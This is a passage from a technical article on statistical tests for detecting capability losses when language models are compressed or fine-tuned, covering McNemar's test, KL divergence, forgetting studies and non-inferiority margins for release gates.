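A gate tests one checkpoint, so it needs only one training run. Comparing two training methods takes many more. Kirouane and Petrocheilos estimate that it would take about 11 runs per method to reliably detect a difference of 6.3 points, and about 40 to detect 3.2 points. Dietterich (1998) made a similar distinction in *Approximate Statistical Tests for Comparing Supervised Classification Learning Algorithms*. For an algorithm that researchers can train only once, he found that McNemar's test was the only one of five with an acceptable rate of false alarms. For an algorithm they can train ten times, he recommended a test that also measures variation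 between training sets.

### McNemar's test

McNemar's test, which Quinn McNemar published in 1947, uses the lost and gained answers directly. In *When LLMs Get Significantly Worse*, Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026) adapted it to language models in a version they call exact and one-sided.

1. Give both models the same items and record whether each answer is right.
2. Discard every item on which the models agree, whether both are right or both are wrong.
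3. Count the lost answers, b, and the gained answers, c, among the items that remain.
4. Assume for the moment that the models are equally accurate. Each flip is then as likely to be a gain as a loss, like a fair coin toss.
5. Calculate the probability of at least b heads in b + c tosses. This is the p-value:

p = [C(b + c, b) + C(b + c, b + 1) + … + C(b + c, b + c)] / 2^(b + c)

Here C(m, k) is the number of ways to choose k items out of m. If p is below a limit set in advance, usually 5%, the team concludes that the adapted model really is less accurate.

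Suppose the model that fell from 70% to 68% lost 60 correct answers and gained 40. A fair coin gives 60 or more heads in 100 tosses with a probability of about 0.03, so the drop is significant at the usual 0.05 level. A team that had only the two scores and treated them as independent would get about 0.17 and dismiss the drop as noise. The table shows how the result depends on the number of flipped answers.

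| Lost | Gained | Drop | p, McNemar | p, scores treated as independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 10 | 2 points | 0.001 | 0.17 |
| 60 | 40 | 2 points | 0.03 | 0.17 |
| 160 | 140 | 2 points | 0.14 | 0.17 |

The independent calculation overstates the error in the difference because it ignores that both models took the same test. If the test happens to contain many easy items, both scores rise, and this shared variation cancels when the team subtracts one score from the other. Combining the two models' separate standard errors counts this variation twice. In the example, that gives a standard error of 2.1 points for the difference, while the correct figure is close to √(flip rate/n), or 1 point at a flip rate of 10%. If the models' errors were independent, about 43% of the items would flip and the two methods would agree.

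The test discards 900 of the 1,000 items because an item that both models solve is no evidence of which is better. Since the test ignores these items, the p-value doesn't measure the size of the loss. With 60 lost and 40 gained answers on a test of 10,000 items, p would again be 0.03, although the score would have fallen by only 0.2 percentage points. A high p-value also doesn't show that a loss is small. Showing that takes a different kind of test.

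The one-sided version tests only for losses, which suits a gate. *MameLoshnLM* (2026) uses the two-sided version to compare a Yiddish language model with Llama 3.1 8B, because either model could have been better. For 60 losses and 40 gains, the two-sided p-value is about 0.057, which is twice the one-sided value and above the 5% limit. A team therefore has to choose the version before it sees the results.

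### Related items and repeated attempts

The coin-toss calculation assumes that the items are independent, but in many benchmarks they are not. DROP, a reading test, has several questions about each passage. MGSM contains the same 250 mathematics questions in ten languages. If an adapted model starts failing the same six questions in all ten languages, the test records 60 lost answers, but the evidence is closer to that from six independent losses.

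Miller corrects for this by grouping related items into clusters and including the correlations within each cluster in the standard error. For Anthropic models, the correction increased the standard error from 0.44 to 1.34 points on DROP and from 0.86 to 1.62 on MGSM. The Yiddish comparison counts the tokens each model handles correctly. Tokens from the same sentence share its difficulties, so p-values based on tokens may also be too small.

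Repeated attempts at one item are also related. Suppose a team runs the whole test three times and gets 60 losses and 40 gains each time. Entering the totals of 180 losses and 120 gains in McNemar's test would lower p from 0.03 to about 0.0003, although the team has tested no new items. Kübler and colleagues instead average the attempts on each item and subtract the adapted model's average from the original's. They then reverse the sign of each difference at random and recalculate the overall drop, many thousands of times. The p-value is the share of these recalculated drops that are at least as large as the real one. This also works for tests that give partial credit.

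The test was tried on gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI, with 24 attempts per item on two hard benchmarks. It did not flag an ordinary rerun. Limiting the model to 32,000 tokens of context instead of 128,000 lowered its score by seven points, and the test flagged this drop even though the weights had not changed.

Combining pairing with repetition makes smaller differences detectable. For HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, Wang estimates that two typical models must differ by about 11 points for the difference to be significant in an independent comparison. Pairing reduces this threshold to 8 points, and pairing with averaged attempts reduces it to between 2 and 4.

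### Kübler and colleagues' experiments

The largest trial of McNemar's test for this purpose involved compressed models, not models trained for a new domain. Kübler and colleagues at Amazon tested whether methods that make a model cheaper to run also make it worse. Most of the methods were forms of quantization, which stores a model's weights or intermediate results with fewer bits. The trial used 25,282 items from six benchmarks: MMLU-Pro, IFEval, hard mathematics problems, graduate-level science questions and two collections of reasoning tasks.

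They first made four changes to an 8-billion-parameter Llama model that in theory have no effect. They ran the same command again, switched to other serving software, used one chip instead of eight, and moved to an older type of chip. These changes flipped between 1.3% and 2.8% of the answers, but the score never moved by more than 0.15 points and the test flagged none of them. In the plain rerun, nearly all the flips were on the mathematics problems, where 162 answers went from right to wrong and 166 from wrong to right. On four of the other five benchmarks, no answers flipped.

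The table sets that rerun beside four altered models. The p-values come from all the items of a comparison taken together.

| Model and change | Flip rate | Lost | Gained | Change in score | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8B, same command again | 1.3% | 163 | 168 | +0.02 | 0.63 |
| 8B, 8-bit version | 8.7% | 1,095 | 1,106 | +0.04 | 0.60 |
| 8B, 8-bit memory of earlier tokens | 9.0% | 1,241 | 1,042 | −0.79 | 0.00002 |
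| 70B, 8-bit memory of earlier tokens | 4.2% | 453 | 395 | −0.29 | 0.025 |
| 8B, pruned and distilled | 21.0% | 2,981 | 2,325 | −2.59 | below 0.00001 |

The second and third rows have almost the same flip rate, but losses clearly outnumber gains only in the third. A rule that tolerates drops of up to two points would have passed both, along with the 70-billion-parameter model.

The evidence is very strong for the 0.79-point loss and much weaker for the 0.29-point loss. Kübler and colleagues combined the benchmarks in three ways and flagged a model if any of the three p-values was below 5%. For the 70-billion-weight model, the values were 0.025, 0.046 and 0.076. If they had divided the 5% limit by three to allow for three chances of a false alarm, they would not have flagged it. They also tested 13 compressed models, so an occasional false alarm at this level would not be surprising.

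In another case, a 4-bit version of the 70-billion-weight model scored 39 points below the original, and the test flagged the drop. When the researchers ran the same weights in other software, the drop was far smaller, which pointed to a fault in the serving program. A low p-value can rule out luck, but the team still has to find out whether the weights, the prompt or the server caused the loss.

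### From compressed models to fine-tuned ones

McNemar's calculation doesn't depend on what caused the flips, so it applies unchanged to fine-tuned models. The sensitivity it had on quantized models doesn't apply to them, because domain training can flip more answers. Apart from the faulty case, the quantized models flipped between 3% and 13% of answers. The Qwen model further pretrained on mathematics lost about 13% of answers and gained about 6%, even after the correction for guessing.

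A drop of a given size is harder to detect when more answers flip. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true two-point loss, a team needs about 1,500 items if 10% of answers flip and about 4,600 if 30% flip, according to Miller's sample-size formula adjusted for a one-sided test at 5%. Few benchmarks are that large, and the smallest in the Amazon experiments, IFEval, has 541 items. A team can therefore expect its regression suite to miss losses in a heavily changed adapted model that it would detect in a compressed model.

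The pruned and distilled model is the closest of these cases to a fine-tuned model. Its developers removed half of its weights in a regular pattern, then trained the rest to recover the lost performance. The resulting model lost 632 correct mathematics answers and gained 316, and its MMLU-Pro score also fell. But it improved on IFEval and on one of the reasoning tests, where its score rose from 38.5% to 46.6%. Domain training also often improves some abilities while weakening others.

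The main limit of McNemar's test is that it can't detect a loss in one skill when an equal gain in another offsets it. If a compressed model gains about as many correct answers as it loses, random disturbance is a likely explanation, because compression isn't meant to teach the model anything. After domain training, the same balance could hide a real loss, so the team has to sort the changed answers by topic, language and format. Testing each group separately means fewer items per test and many more tests.

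### False alarms across many benchmarks

A test with a 5% significance threshold raises a false alarm on an unharmed model up to one time in 20. If a team runs 20 independent tests, each with a 5% false-alarm rate, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95^20, or about 64%. A gate that blocks release whenever any of the 20 tests gives p < 0.05 would therefore block most unharmed models.

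The Bonferroni correction, the simplest, divides the 5% limit by the number of tests. With 20 tests, each then needs a p-value below 0.25%. This keeps the overall chance of a false alarm under 5%, but real losses must also be larger to count. With 100 flips, 59 losses are enough for a single test at 5%, while the corrected limit requires 65.

Kübler and colleagues offer three ways to combine benchmarks into one decision. One of them, the pooled test, adds up the lost and gained answers across all benchmarks and runs McNemar's test once on the totals. It works best when a model has become slightly worse at everything, because many weak signals add up. But it gives every item the same weight, so MMLU-Pro, with almost half of the items, counts 22 times as much as IFEval.

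That weighting can hide a severe loss on one benchmark. For example, a model might lose 75 answers on IFEval and gain 25, a drop of nine points, while the other five benchmarks together show 1,075 losses and 1,075 gains. Testing IFEval alone gives a p-value below one in a million, but the pooled test gives about 0.15, so the model passes.

An unweighted average of the benchmark scores has the opposite weakness. For the pruned and distilled model, that average rose by 0.4 points because the gains came on small benchmarks, even though the model got 2.6% fewer items right overall.

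The largest-drop test looks for damage in one place. For each benchmark it calculates

z = (lost − gained) / √(lost + gained)

and takes the highest value. Since the highest of several values is often large by luck alone, a computer then replaces every flip on every benchmark with a fair coin toss, again and again, and notes the highest z each time. The p-value is the share of these simulations that reach the real result, so it already allows for the number of benchmarks.

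One of the 8-bit Llama models shows how the pooled test and the largest-drop test can differ. Its overall score fell by only 0.11 points, but on the science questions it lost 17 correct answers and gained 4. The other five benchmarks together had 560 losses and 545 gains. The pooled test gave p = 0.21, while the largest-drop test gave p = 0.014.

Fisher's method combines the p-values of the separate benchmarks by multiplying them. It usually does this by summing their logarithms, multiplying the sum by −2 and comparing the result with a chi-squared distribution with two degrees of freedom per benchmark. If two benchmarks each have p = 0.08, neither would be flagged at the 5% level, but their combined p-value is 0.039. In simulations with up to 20 benchmarks, the pooled test detected widespread losses most often, and the largest-drop test was best at detecting a decline on a single benchmark.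 Fisher's method ranked between them in both cases.

The largest-drop test matters more for a domain-adapted model, because losses like the legal Qwen model's decline in other languages tend to be concentrated. The results of both this test and Fisher's method depend on how the team groups the items, so the team has to fix the groups beforehand. Trying several groupings and reporting the most alarming or most reassuring one makes the p-value meaningless.

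Acting on an alarm from any of the three tests can raise the false-alarm rate to as much as 15%, though the tests usually agree closely enough to keep it lower. A flagged benchmark is worth retesting with new items of the same kind, because rerunning the same items would reduce only the noise in the answers, not the error from an unlucky choice of items.

### Keeping only the items likely to flip

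Items on which the models agree do not affect McNemar's test, so a team could save time by leaving them out, but it is difficult to know in advance which items these will be. Kübler and colleagues ran the 8-billion-parameter Llama model ten times on MMLU-Pro at a temperature of 0.3 and counted how often it solved each item. They removed the items it had solved every time or not at all, which made up almost half of the benchmark.

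The shorter test kept most of the useful items. On the full benchmark, a 4-bit version of the model flipped 2,472 answers, 2,116 of them on items that the shorter test kept. The model with an 8-bit memory flipped 1,864, of which 1,662 were on kept items. On the shorter test, the flip rate rose from 21% to 31% for the 4-bit version and from 15% to 24% for the model with an 8-bit memory, so any tolerance expressed in points would need adjusting.

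It is doubtful that this works for domain training, and Kübler and colleagues tried it only on compressed models. Quantization changes all the weights slightly, so, like a higher sampling temperature, it mostly flips answers that were already uncertain. Fine-tuning instead pushes the weights in a particular direction. If a model trained on short English memos stops working through arithmetic step by step, it may fail problems that it used to solve ten times out of ten. The shorter test leaves out those problems, which are the ones users had most reason to trust the model on.

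Trimming can also bias the comparison. Items that the original model always solves can produce losses but almost never gains, while items it never solves can produce only gains. In compressed models, the few flips in the two groups may roughly cancel out. But if domain training damages well-known material and teaches little new outside the domain, removing both groups deletes more losses than gains and makes the adapted model look better than it is.

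Before relying on a shorter test, a team can run the full benchmark on several models it has already adapted and count how many of the correct answers those models lost during adaptation are on the items it plans to remove.

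## Whether distance from the original model signals a loss

McNemar's test needs items that can be marked right or wrong, and most companies have far more prompts than answer keys. Measuring how far the adapted model's behaviour has moved from the original's requires no answer key. People who compress models often choose between versions this way, without running benchmarks. The method works only if a greater distance means a greater loss of capability.

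### Measures of distance

The flip rate is one measure of distance, but it still requires an answer key. Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence doesn't, because it compares the probabilities that two models give to each possible next token. If the original model gives token i the probability p_i and the adapted model gives it q_i,

KL = Σ p_i × ln(p_i / q_i).

The result is zero when the two sets of probabilities are identical. Suppose two adapted models have to complete "The capital of Australia is", and only three cities are possible:

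| Next word | Original | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canberra | 60% | 30% | 90% |
| Sydney | 30% | 60% | 5% |
| Melbourne | 10% | 10% | 5% |
| KL from the original | 0 | 0.208 | 0.364 |

For model A the sum is 0.6 × ln(0.6/0.3) + 0.3 × ln(0.3/0.6) + 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.1) = 0.416 − 0.208 + 0 = 0.208. Model B has the larger divergence, even though it has only raised the probability of the right city, while model A now gives the wrong city the highest probability. If the labels Canberra and Sydney were swapped, model A would have corrected a mistake by the original model, and its divergence would still be 0.208.

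The formula depends on the order of the two models, and exchanging them changes model B's figure from 0.364 to 0.241. Total variation, a simpler measure, is half the sum of the absolute differences between the probabilities, and it is 0.3 for both models. To apply either measure to a longer text, testers run both models on the same words and average the results over all positions.

Perplexity measures how well a single model predicts a given text. It is the inverse of the geometric mean of the probabilities the model gave to the words that came next. A model that gives two successive words probabilities of 50% and 12.5% has a perplexity of 4, and so does a model that gives both words 25%. Two models can therefore have the same perplexity but make different predictions, just as an adapted model can match the original's accuracy but get questions wrong that the original got right.

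### The case for testing distance

Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy is Not All You Need*, argue that testers of compressed models should report distance as well as accuracy. The argument has four premises:

1. Compressed models keep almost all of their accuracy.
2. Many of their answers change anyway, in both directions.
3. Users notice the difference.
4. A compressed model is supposed to behave like the original.

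The evidence for the first two is good. Dutta and colleagues at Microsoft Research evaluated six quantization methods on seven tests. Accuracy stayed within 2% of the original, but flip rates reached 13.6%, and only one method caused almost no flips. When they removed a model's last layers one at a time, the flip rate rose steadily while accuracy changed little.

Gains keep up with losses even though a four-option question has three wrong options and only one right one. Dutta and colleagues explain this by the model's lead, the gap in probability between its first and second choices. On MMLU, an older four-option relative of MMLU-Pro, a Llama 2 model with 70 billion weights had an average lead of 76 points when it was right and 43 when it was wrong. A small disturbance therefore changes wrong answers more often than right ones. One 4-bit version changed 13.2% of the wrong answers and 5.0%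 of the right ones. About a third of changed wrong answers would become correct by chance alone, and the real share is usually higher. This explains why gains and losses balance under random disturbance, but fine-tuning is not a random disturbance.

The third premise is weaker. Dutta and colleagues didn't involve users in their evaluation. They had GPT-4 score the compressed models' replies in 80 two-turn conversations, read some replies themselves, and found that models with many flips wrote significantly worse replies. But if the replies were worse, compression had damaged an ability that the multiple-choice tests didn't cover. A team can find that kind of damage by scoring written replies directly, without measuring distance from the original model.

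The fourth premise holds for compression, which aims to produce a copy of the model that needs fewer resources to run, but not for domain adaptation, which is meant to change the model.

### The same flip rate with and without a loss

Kübler and colleagues object that the 2% margin within which Dutta and colleagues called accuracy unchanged is arbitrary and ignores sampling error, so real losses can fall inside it. They also show that the flip rate is a poor guide to which models have lost accuracy. Two of their compressed versions of the 8-billion-weight Llama model had nearly equal flip rates (8.71% and 9.03%), but only the second had lost accuracy, by 0.79 points.

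Kübler and colleagues took loose wording in the earlier paper as a rule to block any model with a flip rate of 5% or more. That rule would block both versions, but it would pass an 8-bit version of the 70-billion-parameter Llama model that flipped 4.2% of answers. The 8-bit model had lost 0.61 points, a loss with a p-value of about 0.00001 on McNemar's test.

They object on theoretical grounds that nobody can say what flip rate an unharmed model should have. McNemar's test relies on such a model gaining and losing correct answers equally often, but no principle determines how many answers should flip in total. Some flip even between two runs of the same weights.

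The first of the two Llama versions matches the original's accuracy on six benchmarks but could still be worse at other tasks. A flip rate of 8.71% is a fair reason to test further, though it doesn't indicate what those tests would find.

### Divergence and benchmark scores

KL divergence is more detailed than the flip rate, so it might better separate good models from damaged ones. Nikolić, Hadi Zadeh and colleagues tested this in *Displacement Is Not Direction* (June 2026) on 28 compressed versions of a Qwen 3.6 model and 41 of Devstral Small 2, a coding model. They measured each version's KL divergence from the original on Wikipedia text and its average score on tests of coding, mathematics, tool use and instruction following.

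The table gives rank correlations. A value of −1 in the first row would mean that versions with greater divergence always scored lower. The "close" columns cover only the 17 Qwen and 16 Devstral versions with the smallest divergences.

| KL divergence against | Qwen, all | Qwen, close | Devstral, all | Devstral, close |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average score | −0.72 | 0.00 | −0.86 | −0.24 |
| Number of changed results | +0.97 | +0.94 | +0.92 | +0.55 |
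| Share of changes that are gains | −0.70 | −0.14 | −0.86 | −0.41 |

Across the full range of compression, divergence predicts quality well, because heavily compressed versions are both far from the original and bad. Among the versions someone might deploy, divergence no longer correlates significantly with the average score. Perplexity and other variants, 14 measures in all, gave the same result.

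Nikolić and colleagues explain this by splitting the change in score into two factors:

new score = old score + (changed results / items) × (2f − 1),

where f is the share of changed results that are gains. If 160 of 1,000 results change and only a quarter of the changes are gains, the score falls by eight points. Divergence follows the number of changes closely, but close to the original it reveals little about f.

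The finding for the "close" group is partly circular, because Nikolić and colleagues drew the group's boundary where the correlation was no longer significant. They therefore repeated the analysis with all versions that kept at least 99% of the original's average score, and found correlations of −0.07 for Qwen and −0.23 for Devstral. But these versions have nearly equal scores, which leaves little to predict. Including versions that had lost up to 2.5% strengthened the correlations to −0.55 and −0.47. The groups are also small enough that the analysis could have missed a modest relation. Still, a gate is mostly needed to catch losses of a point or two, and divergence was of little help in that range.

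Divergence on individual prompts also failed to predict which version would solve a problem. Nikolić and colleagues took coding problems that only one of two compressed versions had solved and guessed that it was the version that diverged less from the original model on that prompt. Across five pairs of versions, the guess was right 42% to 49% of the time, slightly worse than chance.

*One Model, Two Precisions* (Khan and T, 2026) examines a related question, whether disagreement between an 8-bit copy of a model and a coarser copy reveals which answers are wrong. It tests two small Qwen 3 models on 8,398 multiple-choice questions. For the smaller model, the copies disagreed more on a randomly chosen wrong answer than on a randomly chosen right one 68.4% of the time. The 8-bit copy's own uncertainty was higher for the wrong answer 68.2% of the time, and measuring it doesn't require running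 a second copy. A team looking for likely errors would do about as well by starting with the answers its model is least sure of.

### What a divergence figure means

KL divergence is hard to interpret, even as a count of changes. In *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models*, Felicio (October 2026) tested 802 altered copies of 19 open models on five collections of text. The copies had been altered by methods including quantization, pruning, removing layers and adding random noise. For each copy, Felicio counted how often the most probable next token changed. Unlike the flip rate, this count ignores whether an answer is right.

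Total variation was close to the number of changed tokens. The median ratio of changed tokens to total variation was 1.05, and 95% of the copies had ratios between 0.89 and 1.29.

The share of top tokens that change is roughly proportional to the square root of KL divergence. If a disturbance doubles in size, the gap between the top two tokens shifts by about twice as much and about twice as many top tokens change, but KL divergence grows fourfold. The constant of proportionality ranged from 0.130 to 0.565 depending on the model and the text, so at a divergence of 0.04, between 2.6% and 11.3% of top tokens would change.

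Most of that range comes from averaging. If each of ten tokens has a divergence of 0.01, the average divergence is 0.01 and the average square root is 0.1. If instead one token has a divergence of 0.1 and the other nine have none, the average divergence is still 0.01, but the average square root is only 0.03, so fewer tokens change. Worked solutions to school mathematics problems resemble the second case, because most of their tokens are nearly certain and a few account for all the divergence.

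When Felicio compared copies across models and texts, the copy with more changed tokens had the lower KL divergence in 10.8% of pairs and the lower total variation in 1.3%. Within one model and one text, both measures almost always ranked the copies correctly. A team that measures distance on several kinds of prompt therefore can't use one KL threshold for all of them.

Neither KL divergence from the original model nor the share of changed tokens shows whether accuracy rose or fell. Felicio pruned a Gemma 3 model with 4 billion weights in two ways. Both gave a KL divergence of 0.10 on school mathematics and changed nearly the same share of tokens, but one pruned model lost 33.3 points of accuracy and the other gained 4.8.

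Felicio did not test fine-tuning and warns against assuming that the ratio holds for fine-tuned models. The near-perfect match with total variation depends on compression disturbing a model's predictions much as random noise would. A team would therefore have to count changed tokens on a few of its own adapted models before relying on the ratio.

### Divergence and forgetting after further training

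The best evidence that distance matters for trained models comes from *RL's Razor*, an MIT study by Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025). They trained a small Qwen 2.5 model on mathematics, chemistry questions or software tool use, using both supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning with dozens of settings. They then measured forgetting on six general benchmarks, including IFEval. Among models that did equally well on the new task, those trained by reinforcement learning had forgotten less.

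Shenfeld and colleagues attribute the difference in forgetting between reinforcement learning and supervised fine-tuning to how far each moves the model from the original, measured as KL divergence on the new task. Reinforcement learning adjusts responses that the model already tends to write, so it usually finds a solution close to the starting point. Supervised fine-tuning can pull the model towards examples very unlike its own writing. If divergence on the new task predicts forgetting whatever the training method, as they propose, a team could use it to estimate general losses without running general tests.

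How well divergence from the original model predicts forgetting depends on the experiment. In a toy three-layer network, a curve based on divergence explained 96% of the variation in forgetting. That network had learned to tell odd digits from even ones and to recognize clothes, and was then trained further on the digits alone. For the language models, the figure was 71%. Shenfeld and colleagues attributed the rest to measurement noise.

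In the toy network, divergence explained more of the variation in forgetting than any other measure Shenfeld and colleagues tried. The size of the change in the weights explained 34% to 58%, and changes in the network's internal activity explained 52% to 55%. A further experiment suggests that divergence is more than a by-product of forgetting. The network could label an even digit with any even number and be right, so many sets of training labels were equally correct. Shenfeld and colleagues calculated the set that would keep the network closest to its starting point, and supervised training on those labels caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning.

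Other studies of language models have found a weaker link. *Retaining by Doing* (October 2025) reports a correlation of 0.52 between divergence and the drop on other tasks, pooled across all its models, methods and datasets. Divergence therefore accounts for 27% of the variation in that drop, and a larger divergence did not always mean more forgetting. In *Robust Policy Optimization to Prevent Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026), scores for safety and helpfulness fell as fine-tuned models moved further from the original, though they fell less for larger models. *Denser ≠ Better* (2026) builds a mathematical result on the "KL-forgetting law", but it assumes the law and so adds no evidence for it.

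The test closest to domain adaptation is by Padmanabhan, Gul and Goyal (2026), in *Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities*. They trained chat models on invented news articles or on biomedical documents, then compared divergence on the training documents with losses on IFEval and a hard mathematics test:

| Model and documents | Correlation with IFEval loss | Correlation with mathematics loss |
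|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, news | +0.22 | +0.54 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, biomedical | −0.54 | +0.39 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, news | +0.51 | +0.50 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, biomedical | −0.55 | −0.40 |

On biomedical documents, three of the four correlations are negative, so the models that had moved further from the original tended to lose less. Each correlation is based on only six trained models, so it would have to exceed about 0.81 in either direction to be significant at the 5% level. Such a small sample can't rule out a link, but a reliable one should have shown up more clearly.

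Padmanabhan and colleagues also tried adding a penalty for KL divergence during training. A small Qwen model that scored 37.2% in mathematics fell to 23.9% after ordinary fine-tuning on the news articles, but only to 36.2% with the penalty. The penalty didn't help on biomedical documents, where the model scored 28.2% with it and 29.7% without it. Llama's IFEval score after training on news was also lower with the penalty (64.9%) than without it (68.1%). Keeping a model closer to the original can protect its other abilities, but a team has to test whether it has done so.

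### Distance as an alarm

An adapted model's distance from the original is most informative on prompts outside the domain. A legal model should differ from the original on legal questions, so a large divergence there mainly confirms that training had an effect. There is much less reason for the model to differ on Portuguese recipes or long division. *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting* (2026) measures divergence on tasks that the researchers want the model to retain.

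A team can collect several hundred prompts for each general use it cares about and have the original model answer them once. At each later checkpoint, the adapted model is run on those stored answers, and a program compares the two models' probabilities at every token. The adapted model doesn't generate any text, and nobody has to supply correct answers. Storage is manageable if the team saves probabilities for only the most probable tokens at each position. For the Qwen 3.6 model, Nikolić and colleagues calculate that saving every probability for a million tokens of text would take about 500 gigabytes, while saving only the top 60 at each position would take less than half a gigabyte.

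The team can then compare the divergence on each group of prompts with that of earlier adapted models it has fully tested. An unusual rise in one group shows where to run proper benchmarks. Such a check might have helped with the legal Qwen model that got worse in other languages, since it could have drawn attention to languages nobody had planned to test. It can also quickly catch gross damage, such as that from a faulty conversion of the weights, before anyone runs a full evaluation.

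Some good models would fail a pass/fail test based on distance from the original model. If legal training teaches a model to skip its opening pleasantries, the probabilities change at the start of every reply, in every language, but nothing of value is lost. Correcting the original model's mistakes also increases the distance.

A divergence alarm would also pass some dangerous models. Suppose the original model refuses a harmful request in 200 tokens and gives the first token of the refusal a probability of 99%, while the adapted model gives that token only 10% and would usually start to comply. The divergence at that token is about 2.2. But the divergence is measured on the original model's stored refusal, and once the first token is in place, the adapted model may predict the rest just as the original did. In that case, the average divergence over the 200 tokens is about 0.011, which is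 below the boundary that Nikolić and colleagues drew around their near-original versions. The team can discover that the model now complies only by letting it write its own response and scoring the result, so the refusal test is still needed when the divergence is low.

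## How large a loss a gate should allow

If a gate blocks an adapted model only when its score has dropped significantly on McNemar's test, a team can get more models through the gate by testing them on fewer items.

Suppose adaptation changes whether a model's answer is correct on 10% of IFEval's 541 prompts. If the model loses 33 correct answers and gains 21, its score falls by 2.2 points, but the p-value is about 0.07, so the drop isn't significant and the model passes the gate. Even a true loss of two points would produce a significant drop only about 40% of the time on IFEval, and less than a quarter of the time on GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level science questions. Finding no significant drop on a small benchmark is therefore weak evidence that a model has kept its ability.

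### The non-inferiority test

Medical researchers face the same problem when they compare a new drug with an established one, because a trial with too few patients will rarely find a significant difference. They therefore use a non-inferiority test, which assumes that the new drug is worse by at least a certain margin unless the trial rules that out. Under the US Food and Drug Administration's guidance *Non-Inferiority Clinical Trials to Establish Effectiveness* (2016), the upper limit of the confidence interval for the new drug's shortfall must lie below that margin, which the researchers set in advance.

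For two language models that answer the same N items, the upper limit is approximately

upper limit = observed loss + 1.645 × √(flip rate/N).

The square root is the standard error of the difference between the scores. With the factor 1.645, a model whose true loss equals the margin will pass about 5% of the time.

With a flip rate of 10% and no observed drop on IFEval, the upper limit on the loss is 2.2 points, so the adapted model has to beat the original by at least two prompts to meet a two-point margin. On MMLU-Pro, which has 12,032 questions, only about 0.5 points are added to the observed loss, so a model that scores one point below the original passes.

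McNemar's test would show that same one-point drop to be statistically significant, because chance alone rarely produces so large a drop on so many questions. The two results are compatible because the loss is real but smaller than the team had decided to tolerate. The FDA guidance gives an example of a drug that is clearly worse than the established one but still passes. It also gives an example of the opposite case, in which a trial finds no difference but is too small for the new drug to pass.

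Drug regulators usually require stronger evidence than the formula above does. The FDA and the European Medicines Agency's draft *Guideline on non-inferiority and equivalence comparisons in clinical trials* (2025) both use a two-sided 95% interval. Using that interval here would replace 1.645 with 1.96 and halve the chance of wrongly passing a model whose loss equals the margin. On IFEval, it would raise the upper limit from 2.2 to 2.7 points.

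### How many items a margin needs

To have an 80% chance of finding a significant drop when the true loss is d, a team needs about

N = flip rate × 6.18/d²

items, with d as a fraction, so that one point is 0.01. The number 6.18 is (1.645 + 0.842)², where 0.842 corresponds to the 80% chance. The same formula gives the number of items with which a truly unharmed model has an 80% chance of passing a margin of d.

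| Loss or margin | Flip rate 5% | Flip rate 10% | Flip rate 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 points | 340 | 690 | 1,370 |
| 2 points | 770 | 1,550 | 3,090 |
| 1 point | 3,090 | 6,180 | 12,360 |
| 0.5 points | 12,360 | 24,720 | 49,440 |

Halving the margin quadruples the number of items needed. At a flip rate of 20%, even MMLU-Pro is slightly too small for a one-point margin. At a flip rate of 10%, a test on GPQA Diamond's 198 questions is likely to detect only losses above about 5.6 points.

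*Certifying Compressed Language Models* (Singh, 2026) used this formula to estimate how many items it takes to show that a compressed model is within two points of its original. The flip rates came from 1,707 published comparisons, each of one model on one task. At the typical flip rate for each benchmark, MMLU-Pro would need 827 items, GPQA (the collection that includes GPQA Diamond) 749, and IFEval 800. IFEval has fewer than that, so it is too small even for a typical compressed model. Compression flipped 14% of MMLU answers and only 4.8% of GPQA answers, so MMLU would need 2,164 items, almost three times as many as GPQA, even though GPQA's questions are harder.

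Singh says these figures give an 80% chance of passing a two-sided test, which requires the compressed model to score within two points of the original in either direction. They are too low for that, because an unchanged model has a 20% chance of missing on each side and so would pass only 60% of the time. They are suitable for a gate, which tests only for losses.

They also assume that the true loss is zero. If a model has lost one point and the margin is two, the test needs four times as many items, because it has to distinguish a loss of one point from a loss of two. Domain training can raise the number further. The mathematics-trained Qwen model has a flip rate of about 19%, and at that rate a two-point margin requires about 2,900 items even if the true loss is zero.

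Each test in a suite needs more items than a single test would. If an unharmed model has an 80% chance of passing each of ten independent tests, it has only an 11% chance of passing all ten. To restore an 80% chance of passing the whole suite, each test needs about 2.2 times as many items.

*Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), which the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science wrote for nine countries and the European Union, recommends checking a benchmark's size with a power analysis and balancing the number of items and attempts against cost. The guide doesn't cover how to interpret results, so a team has to decide for itself how large a loss to allow. A draft guide that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) opened for public comment in January 2026 covers choosing benchmarks, running tests and reporting results,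 according to NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*.

### Where the formulas fail

The formula for the upper limit is unreliable when few answers flip. If none of 50 answers flips, it gives an upper limit of zero, even though a model that loses 5% of all answers would still show no losses on 50 items about 8% of the time. Having few flips also makes the sample size estimates too low. With 20 flips on GPQA Diamond, the exact McNemar test requires 15 losses against 5 gains, a drop of 5.1 points, while the approximation requires only 3.7 points. When flips are scarce, a team should use an exact test or a score test designed for paired results.

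Both formulas also overstate the evidence when items are related. *Beyond Point Estimates* (2026) describes a non-inferiority test for such clustered data.

The right interval also depends on whether the team wants to know about only the listed questions or all similar ones, which require a wider interval. According to NIST's *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, a 2026 summary of a longer report, some pairs of models differed significantly on GPQA Diamond itself but not on the wider population of questions. Likewise, an adapted model could pass a gate that covers only the listed questions while the result for similar questions remains inconclusive. The formulas above cover similar questions, as a general-purpose gate usually should.

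No formula can correct for a test that doesn't work. Careless testing tends to hide differences, which a team trying to prove an improvement will notice, but in a non-inferiority test it produces passes. According to the EMA draft, an insensitive trial makes two treatments look more alike than they are.

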